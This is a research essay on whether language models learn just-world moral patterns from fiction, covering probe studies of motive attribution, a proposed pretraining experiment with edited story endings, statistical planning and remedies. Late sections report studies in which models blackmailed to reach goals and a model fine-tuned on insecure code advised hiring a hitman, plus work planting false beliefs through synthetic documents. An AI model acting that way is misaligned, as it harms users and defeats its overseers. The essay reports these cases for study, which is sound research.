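The models differed most from people on duty when the doctor went to the newspaper. People then became more doubtful about the doctor's sense of duty, while the models' judgments shifted much less in that direction.

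Gemma rated the doctor who kept quiet 0.85 points lower on concern for others than people did. The gap between the doctor who reported and the one who kept quiet was 1.7 to 2.0 points wider in Gemma's ratings than in people's. But the ratings don't fit a simple division into good and bad, because Gemma also rated the silent doctor lower on self-interest and malice than people did.

#### What the model represents and what it reports

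A model that gives the doctor a low rating for malice may not represent the doctor as malicious, or it may do so internally but give a more polite answer. To try to tell these apart, Wu and Shi used linear probes on Gemma, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal state whether some property is present. They trained one probe for each motive on short texts about 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that gave the person a different motive.

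They then read each probe just before Gemma answered, and put the reading and the answer on the same scale. A score of 1 matches texts that state the motive outright, and 0 matches texts that state its opposite. They treated self-interest as the opposite of concern for others, and the wish to harm as the opposite of duty.

| Motive | Internal, compliance office | Reported, compliance office | Internal, authorities | Reported, authorities |
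|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For both selfish and malicious motives, Gemma's answers were statistically indistinguishable from its internal readings. Gemma apparently gave low ratings for malice because it represented little malice, not because its answers masked a higher internal reading. For duty and concern, the answers were well above the internal readings. Gemma even reported more duty for the original doctor than for people in the training texts who were explicitly acting out of duty.

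The probe for malice seems to work, since its reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the scenario stated that the doctor wanted to harm the colleague. The probe for self-interest is less convincing. A sentence about the two doctors competing for the same position raised Gemma's rating of self-interest by 0.50 on the common scale, but raised the probe's reading by only 0.03. The probe may therefore miss self-interest that a text implies but doesn't state, which weakens the claim that Gemma represents so little of it.

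Wu and Shi also altered Gemma's internal state directly. Pushing it towards the state produced by texts about malice brought the ratings of both self-interest and malice to roughly the human level. The duty rating hardly changed at first as they pushed the state away from duty, then suddenly dropped to well below the human level. This fits the idea that some of the excess in the duty rating arises when the model answers, though Wu and Shi could not say where the model acquired it.

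#### Malice on request

The difference was larger without a list of motives. In another scenario, an insurance employee called Stephan learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. Of the 201 people who explained his behaviour in their own words, between 8.5% and 16.3% in each version mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Such a wish appeared in 0% to 1% of Gemma's completions of the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to". The comparison is slightly uneven because Wu and Shi kept only Gemma's first sentence, which left less room for a second motive.

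Adding one sentence about a grudge against the colleagues raised the figure to between 55% and 93%. Adding a sentence of similar length about Stephan moving his armchair left it at 0% to 7%, so extra detail alone does not explain the increase.

Gemma may be treating the grudge as a planted clue, like the new auditor in a novel. A real employee may dislike his colleagues and still report them because customers are losing money. But people also expect the details in a short description to be relevant, so they might have made the same inference just as often. No human participants saw the version with the grudge.

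Both habits could matter to someone who asks a chatbot about a dispute at work. The chatbot may describe a colleague who complained as purely principled, then as vindictive if the user mentions an old quarrel.

### Punishing every unfair act

Wrongdoers are punished in stories with just-world endings, and some models also punish very readily. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a game in which one player divides 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points can spend up to 9 to reduce the divider's points to zero. They compared 4,068 simulated players, run on four models, with 1,159 adults.

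People punished more often as the division became more unfair, and less often as punishment became more expensive. The models punished more often overall. Their rate jumped between an equal split and a split of 16 to 14, then stayed high as the division became more unfair. Cost mattered less to them, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment was expensive. Asking the players to report their emotions increased punishment among both people and models.

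The all-or-nothing pattern resembles a simple moral tale in which every wrong is serious. A more mundane explanation is that points are worth nothing to a model, so it loses nothing by punishing, and "equal is fair" is an easy rule to apply to two numbers. The models were GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, none released later than January 2025. The two trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, took more account of the points they gave up by punishing, so newer models might well behave differently.

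The newer models that Hosseini and colleagues tested did not deny a heavy drinker a kidney as punishment. This case differs from the game in more than the models' age, because the worst penalty in the game is a lost score. Still, a general tendency to demand that wrongdoers suffer would have appeared in both.

Models can also judge people harshly for their opinions. In the surgery experiment, GPT-4o and Claude were even harsher than people toward the person who thought the man was more likely to be the doctor. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* had predicted that Claude would be the harsher judge because Anthropic trains it on an explicit set of moral principles, an explanation that doesn't involve stories.

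### Stories or post-training?

If models learned a moral pattern from novels in pretraining, base models should already show it. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions on a related bias, the Knobe effect. People tend to call a harmful side effect more intentional than a helpful one, even when the person responsible foresaw the effect and was indifferent to it in both cases. In one of the 80 scenarios, a man releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies. The models rated how intentional each side effect was from 0 to 10. The table shows the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones.

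| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study of 22 people, the difference was 3.15. Post-training appears to have created the bias in all four models and made it almost twice as strong in the largest one as in people. Human writing must contain the same bias, but Raimondi and colleagues suggest that post-training rewards a model for making consistent moral judgements, which predicting text does not require.

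However, a base model may be bad at answering questionnaires. If it gave middling ratings to every scenario, the difference would be close to zero whatever it had learned about harm. Wu and Shi had this problem with the base version of Gemma 4, even though they gave it four example ratings. Its average ratings for texts that stated a motive and texts that stated the opposite differed by only about half a point, compared with at least 2.3 points after post-training. They concluded that comparing the two versions' ratings could not show where the lack of malice came from. Raimondi and colleagues' base models may have had the same problem.

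Post-training would still explain many of the results for current assistants. *CORDA* (2026) argues that a model can look principled because training has taught it to avoid causing harm, and cites evidence that training models as chatbots makes them favour harmful inaction over harmful action. Choosing a kidney patient at random is consistent with this, since the model never has to decide against anybody. Favourable judgements of victims and of people who report fraud are also consistent with training an assistant to be considerate.

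Stories explain the whistleblower results less well than they might seem to. Simple tales have selfless heroes, but in *StoryScope* the main characters of published stories made morally mixed choices more often than those in stories written by models. A model that had learned about motives from published fiction should therefore attribute some spite and ambition to the doctor. The shortage of malice in the results is closer to stories written by models, which have unconvincing villains, than to stories written by people.

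One piece of evidence suggests that post-training is not the only cause. The base version of Gemma 4 was poor at rating motives, but Wu and Shi could still read its internal state, and they found no more sign of malice there than in the post-trained version. The readings, between −0.40 and −0.31, came from only two layers of the model, and the probes for self-interest and concern for others did not pass the researchers' checks in the base version. But if the readings are right, post-training did not remove a suspicion of malice that Gemma had learned from its training text. The base model could have learned to see whistleblowers as heroes from novels or from news reports, which often present them that way.

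## Designing an experiment that isolates the effect of fiction

To isolate the effect of fiction, researchers would have to change the stories a model learns from, keep everything else the same, and see whether its forecasts change. Questioning a finished model cannot show whether it learned a pattern from novels, from news reports or in post-training. No one appears to have run such an experiment on just-world endings, but most of the methods already exist.

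### The vignette test

The experiment needs a way to measure distortion. Each item in the test is a pair of matched vignettes that differ only in whether the act was right or wrong. This is the wrongful version of one pair:

> Dana Whitlock has kept the books at a building-supplies firm for six years. Last spring she discovered that she could approve payments without a second signature. Over the next twelve months she paid $150,000 to a company she had invented, and kept the money. The owner has since gone through the accounts and knows exactly what she did.

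In the right version, Dana paid the $150,000 "to the firm's usual suppliers, and kept the receipts". The last sentence is there because the real rate comes from the fraud examiners' figures, which cover only discovered frauds.

For each version, the researchers ask the model to continue the story to its end and, in a separate prompt, to answer a factual question: "Think of 100 real cases like this one. In how many did a court convict the bookkeeper of a crime over these payments?" A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so it would need text to continue instead, such as the first page of a story or an unfinished sentence from a report on the 100 cases.

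With invented answers from the model, the results might look like this:

| | Embezzler convicted | Honest bookkeeper convicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's stories | 82% | 4% | 78 points |
| In the model's forecasts | 61% | 1% | 60 points |
| In real cases | 39% | about 0% | 39 points |

distortion = 60 − 39 = +21 percentage points

The stories aren't part of this calculation, but they help to interpret its result. If 82% of embezzlers in the model's stories had been convicted, but the model had forecast a 39% conviction rate for real ones, it would have learned the convention without applying it to its forecasts. If its forecasts were more punitive than its stories, the error would probably have some other source, such as court reports.

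The two requests should go in separate conversations, although a story may not affect later answers much. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed how a model internally represented what was factual, and one about a language model becoming conscious changed it somewhat more. The researchers tried only these two stories, and neither resembles a story about an everyday crime.

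Researchers also need to fix the wording and the analysis before anyone sees the answers. Cummins re-examined a published study that had used a model to simulate survey respondents, and tried 66 alternative set-ups. The correlation between the simulated and human patterns of answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher who could choose a set-up after seeing the answers might find almost any distortion they wanted.

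### Adding or removing novels

The obvious way to test whether fiction causes the distortion is to train one model with fiction and another without it. Few people have tried this. Liu and colleagues report in their survey of research on stories and language models that researchers almost never pretrain models on large volumes of narrative text.

The largest attempt was meant to help Norway's government decide how to compensate authors. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on text that left out publishers' copyrighted books and newspapers. They then trained copies of it further on nine collections of the missing material and tested each copy on 28 tasks, such as translation, reading comprehension and general knowledge.

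| Added text | Words in the collection | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction books | 5.3 billion | −1.40% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.22% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | +6.37% |

Fiction was the only one of the nine additions that lowered the average score, although it also made the model's writing more varied. None of the tasks covered what happens to people who do wrong. Each collection also had only one training run, and every run had the same number of steps. The model therefore probably trained on the fiction more times than on the larger collections, which could account for some of the difference.

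Roland and So trained two versions of BERT on two billion words each, but in one of them novels replaced a quarter of the Wikipedia text. The version trained on novels correctly predicted 66% of hidden words in unfamiliar novels, compared with 54% for the other version. On unfamiliar Wikipedia articles, it scored 63% and the other version 65%. The novels thus made the model much better at predicting fiction and only slightly less accurate on factual text, as one would expect of a model that keeps the two genres separate. But predicting hidden words in an encyclopedia is a very different task from forecasting whether someone will be convicted.

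Even a better version of either study could not isolate the effect of endings, because novels also differ from other text in their dialogue, private thoughts and attention to characters' motives. If a model trained without novels assigned a lower probability to embezzlers going to prison, any of these differences could be the cause. An experiment can avoid this problem by keeping the stories and changing only their endings.

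### Changing only the endings

The experiment would start from an open base model whose training text and post-training recipe are public, such as OLMo 3. The researchers would collect several thousand little-known stories in which one character does wrong and another faces a similar choice and does right. They would then prepare four versions of each:

- **Just:** the wrongdoer comes to harm and the other character does well.
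- **Reversed:** the wrongdoer does well and the other character comes to harm.
- **Ambiguous:** the story ends without making clear what happens to either.
- **No ending:** the story stops before the outcome, and an extra scene in the middle makes up the length.

Each version would come with and without a "Fiction" label at the top. That makes eight collections of equal length, and the researchers would continue pretraining a separate copy of the model on each. Two more copies would serve as controls. One would train on ordinary text alone, to show what extra training does by itself. The other would train on non-fiction documents that state outright that nearly all embezzlers go to prison. If even those documents failed to change the forecasts, finding no effect from the stories would be weak evidence that fiction has none.

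#### How much text the model needs

In the experiments of Slocum and colleagues, models usually began to adopt a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million word pieces. An experiment with stories would probably need far more. Tice and colleagues tried to teach good behaviour with two sets of stories, containing about 880 million and 346 million word pieces, and the stories still had much less effect than the other documents they used.

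A reasonable starting point is the shortest of their successful experiments. They trained a fully pretrained model on another billion tokens, half from new documents about well-behaved AI and half repeated from earlier training. After post-training, this model made the bad choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen ten times as many such documents throughout pretraining.

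There is some evidence that a model can learn a belief that its training text only implies. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions reflected a single belief about oneself, such as being incapable, but at most 1.2% of the reactions contained words naming that belief. On kinds of questions that the training had not covered, such as how to explain an event, the models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training. The training also affected unrelated tasks. When asked factual questions they could answer, models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable replied "I don't know" three to six times as often as those trained on the opposite belief.

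Those reactions were the model's own replies, whereas a novel is about other people. Wu and colleagues found that the shift shrank but did not disappear when they presented the same sentences to Llama 3.1 8B in other ways. It fell from 22.0 points to 16.5 when the sentences were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and to 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet.

#### Why to start from a base model

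Training a finished assistant on the stories would take less compute, but it could create the confusion that the experiment is meant to detect. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* describes an experiment in which researchers trained the assistant version of Qwen3-14B on machine-written documents about an AI's hidden habits. The probability that the model assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%, although the documents had nothing to do with him.

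The researchers reduced this damage by training the base model instead, recording how its weights changed, and adding the same changes to the assistant. This gave an estimate of 25% for Harry Potter. The shortcut, which they call grafting, avoids repeating post-training and would be useful for trial runs. For the main experiment, it would be safer to give every copy the same full post-training and test each one before and after. An effect that appeared only before post-training would still matter to the theory, but it wouldn't change the answers that chatbot users get.

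#### What the fiction label can show

The label tests whether a model uses signs of genre to keep stories out of its forecasts. People who ask for forecasts don't label their questions, so the researchers would have to decide what to do when the label is missing. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), each document began with the web address it came from, except in the last 10% of training, so that the model would also work without one. The same approach would suit a fiction label if the last tenth of training contained only ordinary text. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) notes that it has been unclear how such labels affect a model that no longer sees them.

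A label could also reduce leakage by making the model learn less. In the experiments on Qwen3-14B, a tag at the start of every document lowered the assistant's average belief in well-known fictional things from 52% to 26%, but it also weakened the habit that the documents were supposed to teach by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The story half of the vignette test can check for this problem. If a model trained on labelled stories still writes just endings but its forecasts have not changed, the label has kept the convention within fiction. If the model no longer writes just endings either, it may have learned little from the stories.

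#### Which result would support which claim

| Claim | Supporting result |
|---|---|
| Stories exaggerate justice | Before any editing, the moral outcome difference in the stories is larger than the real one for the same acts. |
| The pattern leaks into factual answers | The model trained on just endings forecasts a larger moral outcome difference for real people than the one trained on reversed endings. |
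| Leakage makes the answers wrong | The forecasts of the model trained on just endings are further from the real rates than those of the model trained on stories without endings. |

Leakage from fiction could shift a model's forecasts without making them less accurate. If the distortion is +16 points without endings and +21 with just endings, the endings have added five points of error. If the figures were −8 and −3, the same five-point shift would have made the forecasts more accurate.

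Testing the first claim requires a representative sample of the fiction in the model's training text, since stories chosen to suit the experiment may not be typical. Training only on just endings may also give an unrealistic measure of leakage, because no library consists entirely of them. Training another copy of the model on the original, unedited endings would give a more realistic figure.

### How many vignettes and training runs

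Suppose the researchers want to be able to detect a shift of five points in the predicted moral outcome difference. They give the same vignettes to two models and, for each vignette, subtract one model's predicted difference from the other's. Suppose these results vary from vignette to vignette with a standard deviation of 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need

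n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 5² ≈ 71 vignettes

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. If each model received different vignettes, and the predicted differences varied by 20 points within each group, the number would be

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5² ≈ 251 vignettes for each model

Using the same vignettes for each model lets the researcher detect smaller differences, because some vignettes are harder than others for every model, and subtracting the scores vignette by vignette removes that variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a test with 164 programming problems. Two models must differ by about 11 percentage points for a simple comparison of their averages to be reliable. A difference of 2 to 4 points is enough if the researcher compares the models problem by problem and averages several answers to each problem.

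The 71 vignettes have to be substantially different, because the researchers would learn little more from ten versions of Dana's story with new names and sums of money than from one. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a reading test with many questions about each passage and found that the margin of error was three times as large once he accounted for questions sharing a passage. The assumed spread of 15 points could also be too low. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the true spread were 25 points, the experiment would need about 196 vignettes.

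Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to make answers more consistent, because always taking the model's most likely answer can change the average as well as the noise. This could badly distort the results here. A model that convicts Dana in 60% of its stories might convict her in all of them at zero temperature, making a moderate leaning look like a certainty.

Adding more vignettes cannot make up for having only one training run per collection. Two models trained on the same stories in different random orders will give slightly different forecasts. Suppose their average predicted differences have a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. If the researchers compared one run from each collection on 71 vignettes and ignored this variation, they would report an effect about 30% of the time even if the endings had none. With 200 vignettes, the false alarm rate would rise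 to about half, because the test would measure the accidental difference between the two runs more precisely.

With r runs for each collection, the uncertainty in the comparison is

standard error = √(15²/n + 2 × 2²/r)

For the same 80% chance of detecting five points, the standard error must be no more than about 1.8 points. Two hundred vignettes and four runs per collection would just meet that limit. Five or six runs would be safer, since four give only a rough idea of how much runs vary. The assumed variation of 2 points between runs may be optimistic. When the researchers who developed grafting repeated one comparison with three random starts, the result ranged from 37 to 44 points.

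This is feasible because the runs are short. Tice and colleagues could not repeat their full pretraining runs because each needed about 20,000 hours of processor time. Six runs for each of the ten collections, at a billion word pieces per run, would total 60 billion word pieces, about a ninth of one of those pretraining runs. Post-training would use more, at roughly four billion word pieces per model, but the total would still be smaller than one of their full runs.

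### What could go wrong

Famous stories would make poor material because the model has already learned how they end. An edition of *David Copperfield* in which Uriah Heep retires rich would conflict with the original and with every summary and school essay about it in the model's earlier training data. Newly generated stories would avoid this problem but introduce patterns from the model that wrote them. Obscure stories by human authors are probably the best compromise. The vignettes should also not resemble well-known court cases, or the model may recall a verdict instead of forecasting an outcome.

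Refusals can bias the comparison if training changes how often a model answers. When Slocum and colleagues asked about events too recent for the model to know about, the original model declined to answer about half the time, but the trained one declined only 20% of the time. Their averages included only the questions each model answered. If the original model tended to decline the most uncertain cases, the two averages would describe different sets of questions. It would be better to compare the models only on vignettes that both answered, and to report refusals separately.

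Some refusals are hard to recognise. Cho and Koshiyama left out answers of exactly 50%, which made up between 2% and 30% of the replies, depending on the model. Many of these were probably refusals, but a forecaster can sincerely believe that the chances are even. It may be hard to get a usable number from a base model at all. One in their study gave a readable answer only about 11% of the time.

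The edited endings could read oddly. If the researchers rewrote only the reversed endings, they would be comparing edited stories with unedited ones, so the same editors need to write a new ending for every version. Even then, a novelist who means the thief to be caught will have planted clues in the earlier chapters that a reversed ending will contradict. The researchers could measure how improbable each ending is under the original base model, then rewrite or drop the worst mismatches. They should expect some gap between just and reversed endings, because a model that has learned the convention should assign a lower probability to the reversed ones.

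A change in forecasts might also come from the mood of the stories rather than from whether their endings are just. Reversed endings are likely to be sadder, because readers mind more when a likeable character suffers. Wu and colleagues faced a similar problem and tested whether their models had simply become more positive or negative. This general shift in tone alone accounted for 30% of the variation in how the answers changed, and adding the specific belief raised the figure to 40%.

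Subtracting the honest bookkeeper's predicted risk from the embezzler's removes the effect of a gloomy mood if it changes both risks equally, but not if it changes the risk only for sympathetic people. Two more versions of the stories would help detect the second kind of effect, one in which both characters do well and one in which both come to harm. These versions differ greatly in mood, but the moral outcome difference is zero in both. If they led to different predicted moral outcome differences, the mood of the stories would be at least partly responsible.

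An error in the baseline doesn't affect comparisons between models. If the true conviction rate for discovered embezzlers were 30% instead of 39%, every model's distortion would rise by nine points, and the gap between any two models would stay the same. The researchers could therefore detect leakage even for acts with no reliable records, such as betraying a friend, but they couldn't tell whether it had made the forecasts worse. If the baseline were nine points too high, measured distortions of −8 and −3 would really be +1 and +6, so an apparent improvement would actually be an increase in error.

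### Tracing an answer to its source

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and searches its training text for the source of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models. It finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the 4.6 trillion word pieces of its training text, and takes about four and a half seconds per answer. In one example, the tool traced the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" in a model's Tolkien-style story to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

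OLMoTrace, which finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training data, would be useful for finding memorised plots before the experiment begins. It is much less useful for just-world endings, because thousands of stories can share the pattern without sharing a sentence. Even small changes in wording are a problem. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. It did well on very short passages, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first. Liu, Blanton and colleagues, who built OLMoTrace, also warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer.

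Influence functions come closer to measuring causes. They estimate how much a particular answer would change if one training document had counted for slightly more. They compare the adjustment the document made to the model's internal numbers with the adjustment that would make the answer more likely. If the two adjustments point in the same direction, the document probably made the answer more likely, even if the document and the answer share no words. In principle, this could show whether a forecast that Dana will go to prison was influenced more by crime novels or by court reports.

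Estimating influence requires an amount of calculation that Liu, Blanton and colleagues consider prohibitive for trillions of word pieces, but the edited stories would be a much smaller collection. Researchers could check the estimates directly by removing the hundred stories with the greatest estimated influence on the forecast, training the model again, and comparing the change with the effect of removing a hundred stories at random.

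## Deciding whether to correct a skew, and how

A skewed forecast does harm when it changes someone's decision. Suppose an accounts clerk has found false invoices and asks a chatbot what will happen if she reports her manager. A model that has learned that honesty is rewarded may predict that the company will probably thank her. Reassured, she reports the fraud under her own name without first keeping copies of the invoices or seeing a lawyer. In Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study of prominent corporate frauds, 82% of the named whistleblowers said they had suffered for it at work. But a model that exaggerated the danger could frighten her into silence at a firm that would have treated her well.

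Chatbots may discourage the clerk from reporting the fraud for another reason. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder on dilemmas that included whistleblowing. The four models, now old, favoured inaction more than people did, and also leaned towards answering "no". The clerk might therefore get a "no" whether she asks if she should report the fraud or if she should keep quiet.

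A burglary victim who asks a model whether the police will catch the burglar could be too confident of punishment. In the United States in 2006, there were about 16 arrests for every 100 reported burglaries. If the model's answer leads him to expect an arrest, he may wait for his property to come back instead of claiming on his insurance. If it leads him to think an arrest is almost impossible, he may not report the burglary, which makes an arrest even less likely.

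A bank analyst might ask a model whether other countries will impose sanctions on a government that has seized a neighbour's territory. Sanctions depend on alliances and trade as well as on how serious the wrong was. If the model overestimates their likelihood, the bank may needlessly sell its loans there at a loss, and a foreign ministry with the same forecast may rely on a threat that nobody will carry out. An underestimate may leave the bank with loans it can no longer legally sell.

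Some errors do no harm. Suppose a business owner can pay a lawyer $3,000 to sue an embezzler for $20,000. Ignoring other costs, this is worthwhile if the chance of recovering the money is above 3,000 / 20,000 = 15%. If the true chance is 40% and the model says 60%, the owner should sue anyway. If the true chance is 5% and the model says 25%, the same 20-point error leads to a lawsuit with an expected loss of

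$3,000 − 0.05 × $20,000 = $2,000

### The case for leaving the stories in

Stories with just-world endings may mislead a model about what happens to people who cheat while also teaching it that cheating is wrong. A developer who removed these stories to improve the model's predictions might lose the moral lesson too.

Moral tales can change how children behave, but the punishments in them seem to matter less than the rewards. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (Sai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which an experimenter told 108 children aged five and six not to look at a toy, then left them alone with it. They all looked. The experimenter came back, told each child one of three stories, and asked whether they had peeked. After a story about a boy whose uncle praised him for admitting he had picked flowers, 36% confessed. After one about a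 boy whose father punished him for lying, 14% confessed, which was not reliably more than the 8% who confessed after a story unrelated to honesty.

Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, found a similar pattern in 160 children aged 7 to 11. After the story of George Washington and the cherry tree, 79% were honest, compared with 43% after a neutral story. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* made no reliable difference. However, the study also counted children who had never peeked as honest. Any peeking took place before the story, so some of the gap could be due to chance differences in how many children peeked in each group. Sai and colleagues also cite a Romanian study in which neither kind of story worked.

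The children who confessed may have learned that the adult would praise them for it, rather than that they should tell the truth. But when the experimenter told other children, without any story, that she would be happy if they told the truth, only 14% of those who had peeked confessed. The story about the flowers must have conveyed more than the prospect of approval, or conveyed it more convincingly.

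The main objection to teaching morality through punishment is that people who are honest only from fear of the consequences will stop being honest when there are none. Glaucon makes this point in Plato's *Republic* with the story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, and uses it to seduce the queen and kill the king. The simulated citizens in *Law in Silico* likewise committed more crimes when they expected no punishment. An AI agent that had learned not to falsify accounts because fraudsters go to prison would have no reason not to falsify them when nobody was checking.

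Models can learn norms better when the norms come with reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models in invented situations where an AI could reach its goal by unethical means such as blackmail. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant behaved well in similar situations reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included more of the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

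Fiction also helped. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories described the characters' reasons, feelings and actions. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories mattered, and Tice and colleagues had less success with fiction than with direct descriptions of good behaviour. Still, these results weaken the case for removing stories, because fiction can evidently support good conduct. They also weaken the case for protecting just-world endings, since a model can learn that fraud is wrong because it harms the victims, while also learning that many fraudsters go free.

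### Matching the remedy to the cause

A developer needs to find the cause of a skew before trying to correct it, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. The tests described earlier can help identify the cause.

| Cause of the skew | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the real rate but doesn't apply it to particular cases | It states the overall rate correctly, but its forecasts for individual cases average much higher | Supply the rate with the question |
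| Patterns from fiction leak into factual answers | Models trained on just and reversed endings give different forecasts | Label fiction in pretraining |
| Factual text describes mostly offenders who were caught | The skew remains in a model trained without fiction | Add true accounts of unpunished wrongdoing |
| Post-training favours certain answers | The base model's forecasts are accurate but the assistant's are not | Change post-training |

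### Supplying the real rate

Including the real rate in the question is the easiest remedy and needs no retraining. It could help regardless of what caused the skew, and in Cho and Koshiyama's tests it worked far better than a general warning about optimism.

Choosing the right rate is difficult. A burglary victim who has already called the police needs the arrest rate for reported burglaries, which is almost twice the rate for all burglaries. The 82% figure would probably exaggerate the risk for the clerk. The analyst would have to decide which past seizures of territory were similar enough to count, and a model with a just-world skew might select the ones that led to sanctions.

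Models also have to adjust the rate to the details of the case, and they do this badly. Cho and Koshiyama gave five models questions in which the evidence for an outcome grew steadily stronger or weaker, so the estimates should have steadily risen or fallen. They moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of the tests, depending on the model. A victim who added that a camera had recorded the burglar's face could therefore get a lower estimate than before.

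### Labelling fiction in pretraining

Labels let a model learn from a text without applying its patterns everywhere. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tested conditional training, in which they used automatic scores to mark pretraining text as good or bad, for example by toxicity. When prompted with the "good" mark, the model wrote far less toxic text than a model trained without marks. A developer could similarly mark novels as fiction, then prompt the model for forecasts with the non-fiction mark.

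*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* labels each document with its source rather than its quality. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared several kinds of label. With full web addresses as labels, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched one trained on 100 billion without labels. Labels for quality, or for topic and format, made no noticeable difference to training speed. A fiction label is most like a format label, so it might not speed up training either. But the comparison did not test whether labels keep what a model learns from one genre separate from what it learns from others, which is what matters here.

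Web addresses already contain some information about genre. According to *Beyond URLs* (2025), the site name usually indicates a document's format and quality, while the rest of the address indicates its topic, and models benefit most from having both. The name of a fan-fiction site would reliably identify its documents as stories, but the name of a digital library wouldn't distinguish its novels from its histories, so a developer would still need a program to classify the books.

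Labels can also hide a belief without removing it. In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues put a tag before every document that contained a false claim and mixed these documents with ordinary web pages. The models brought up the claim much less often in answers to unrelated questions, but still treated it as true when asked about the subject. A model trained on labelled novels might similarly stop moralising unprompted but still overestimate how many embezzlers go to prison.

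Labelling is practical mainly for developers who are about to train a new model. It would also do nothing about a skew that comes from court reports.

### Adding accounts of unpunished wrongdoing

More factual accounts of people who got away with it could correct a skew in the non-fiction. Suppose that a collection contains 10,000 accounts of discovered embezzlement, that 6,100 of them end in a conviction, and that the real conviction rate is 39%. If a model simply learned the average, the number of accounts without a conviction that a developer would have to add is

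6,100 / 0.39 − 10,000 ≈ 5,600

Adding many more texts with unjust endings would create a skew in the opposite direction. Generating text in bulk is cheap. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for 40,000 machine-written documents on one subject, or $16 with a cheaper model. True accounts would cost far more because somebody has to find and check them, and nobody can write one about a fraud that was never discovered.

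#### The risk of teaching bad conduct

A model trained on accounts of successful fraud might also learn to behave like the fraudsters. This risk is worth taking seriously because training a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, up from 0% before the training. For example, it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband could hire a hitman.

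The same code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples had openly asked for it, such as to teach a class. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on the intent the assistant appears to have. If so, a newspaper report of an embezzler who escaped prison should be fairly safe to train on, because the assistant is not the wrongdoer and deceives nobody.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, provide some support for this, although they put the bad examples in prompts rather than training on them. They gave a Gemini model the same harmful financial and sporting advice in two forms. When the advice appeared as documents to consult, under 1% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned. When it appeared as an assistant's earlier answers, the rate was 30 to 32 percentage points higher. But telling the model to continue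 in the style of the financial documents raised the rate for those documents from 0% to 68%. Several other models showed no difference between the two forms.

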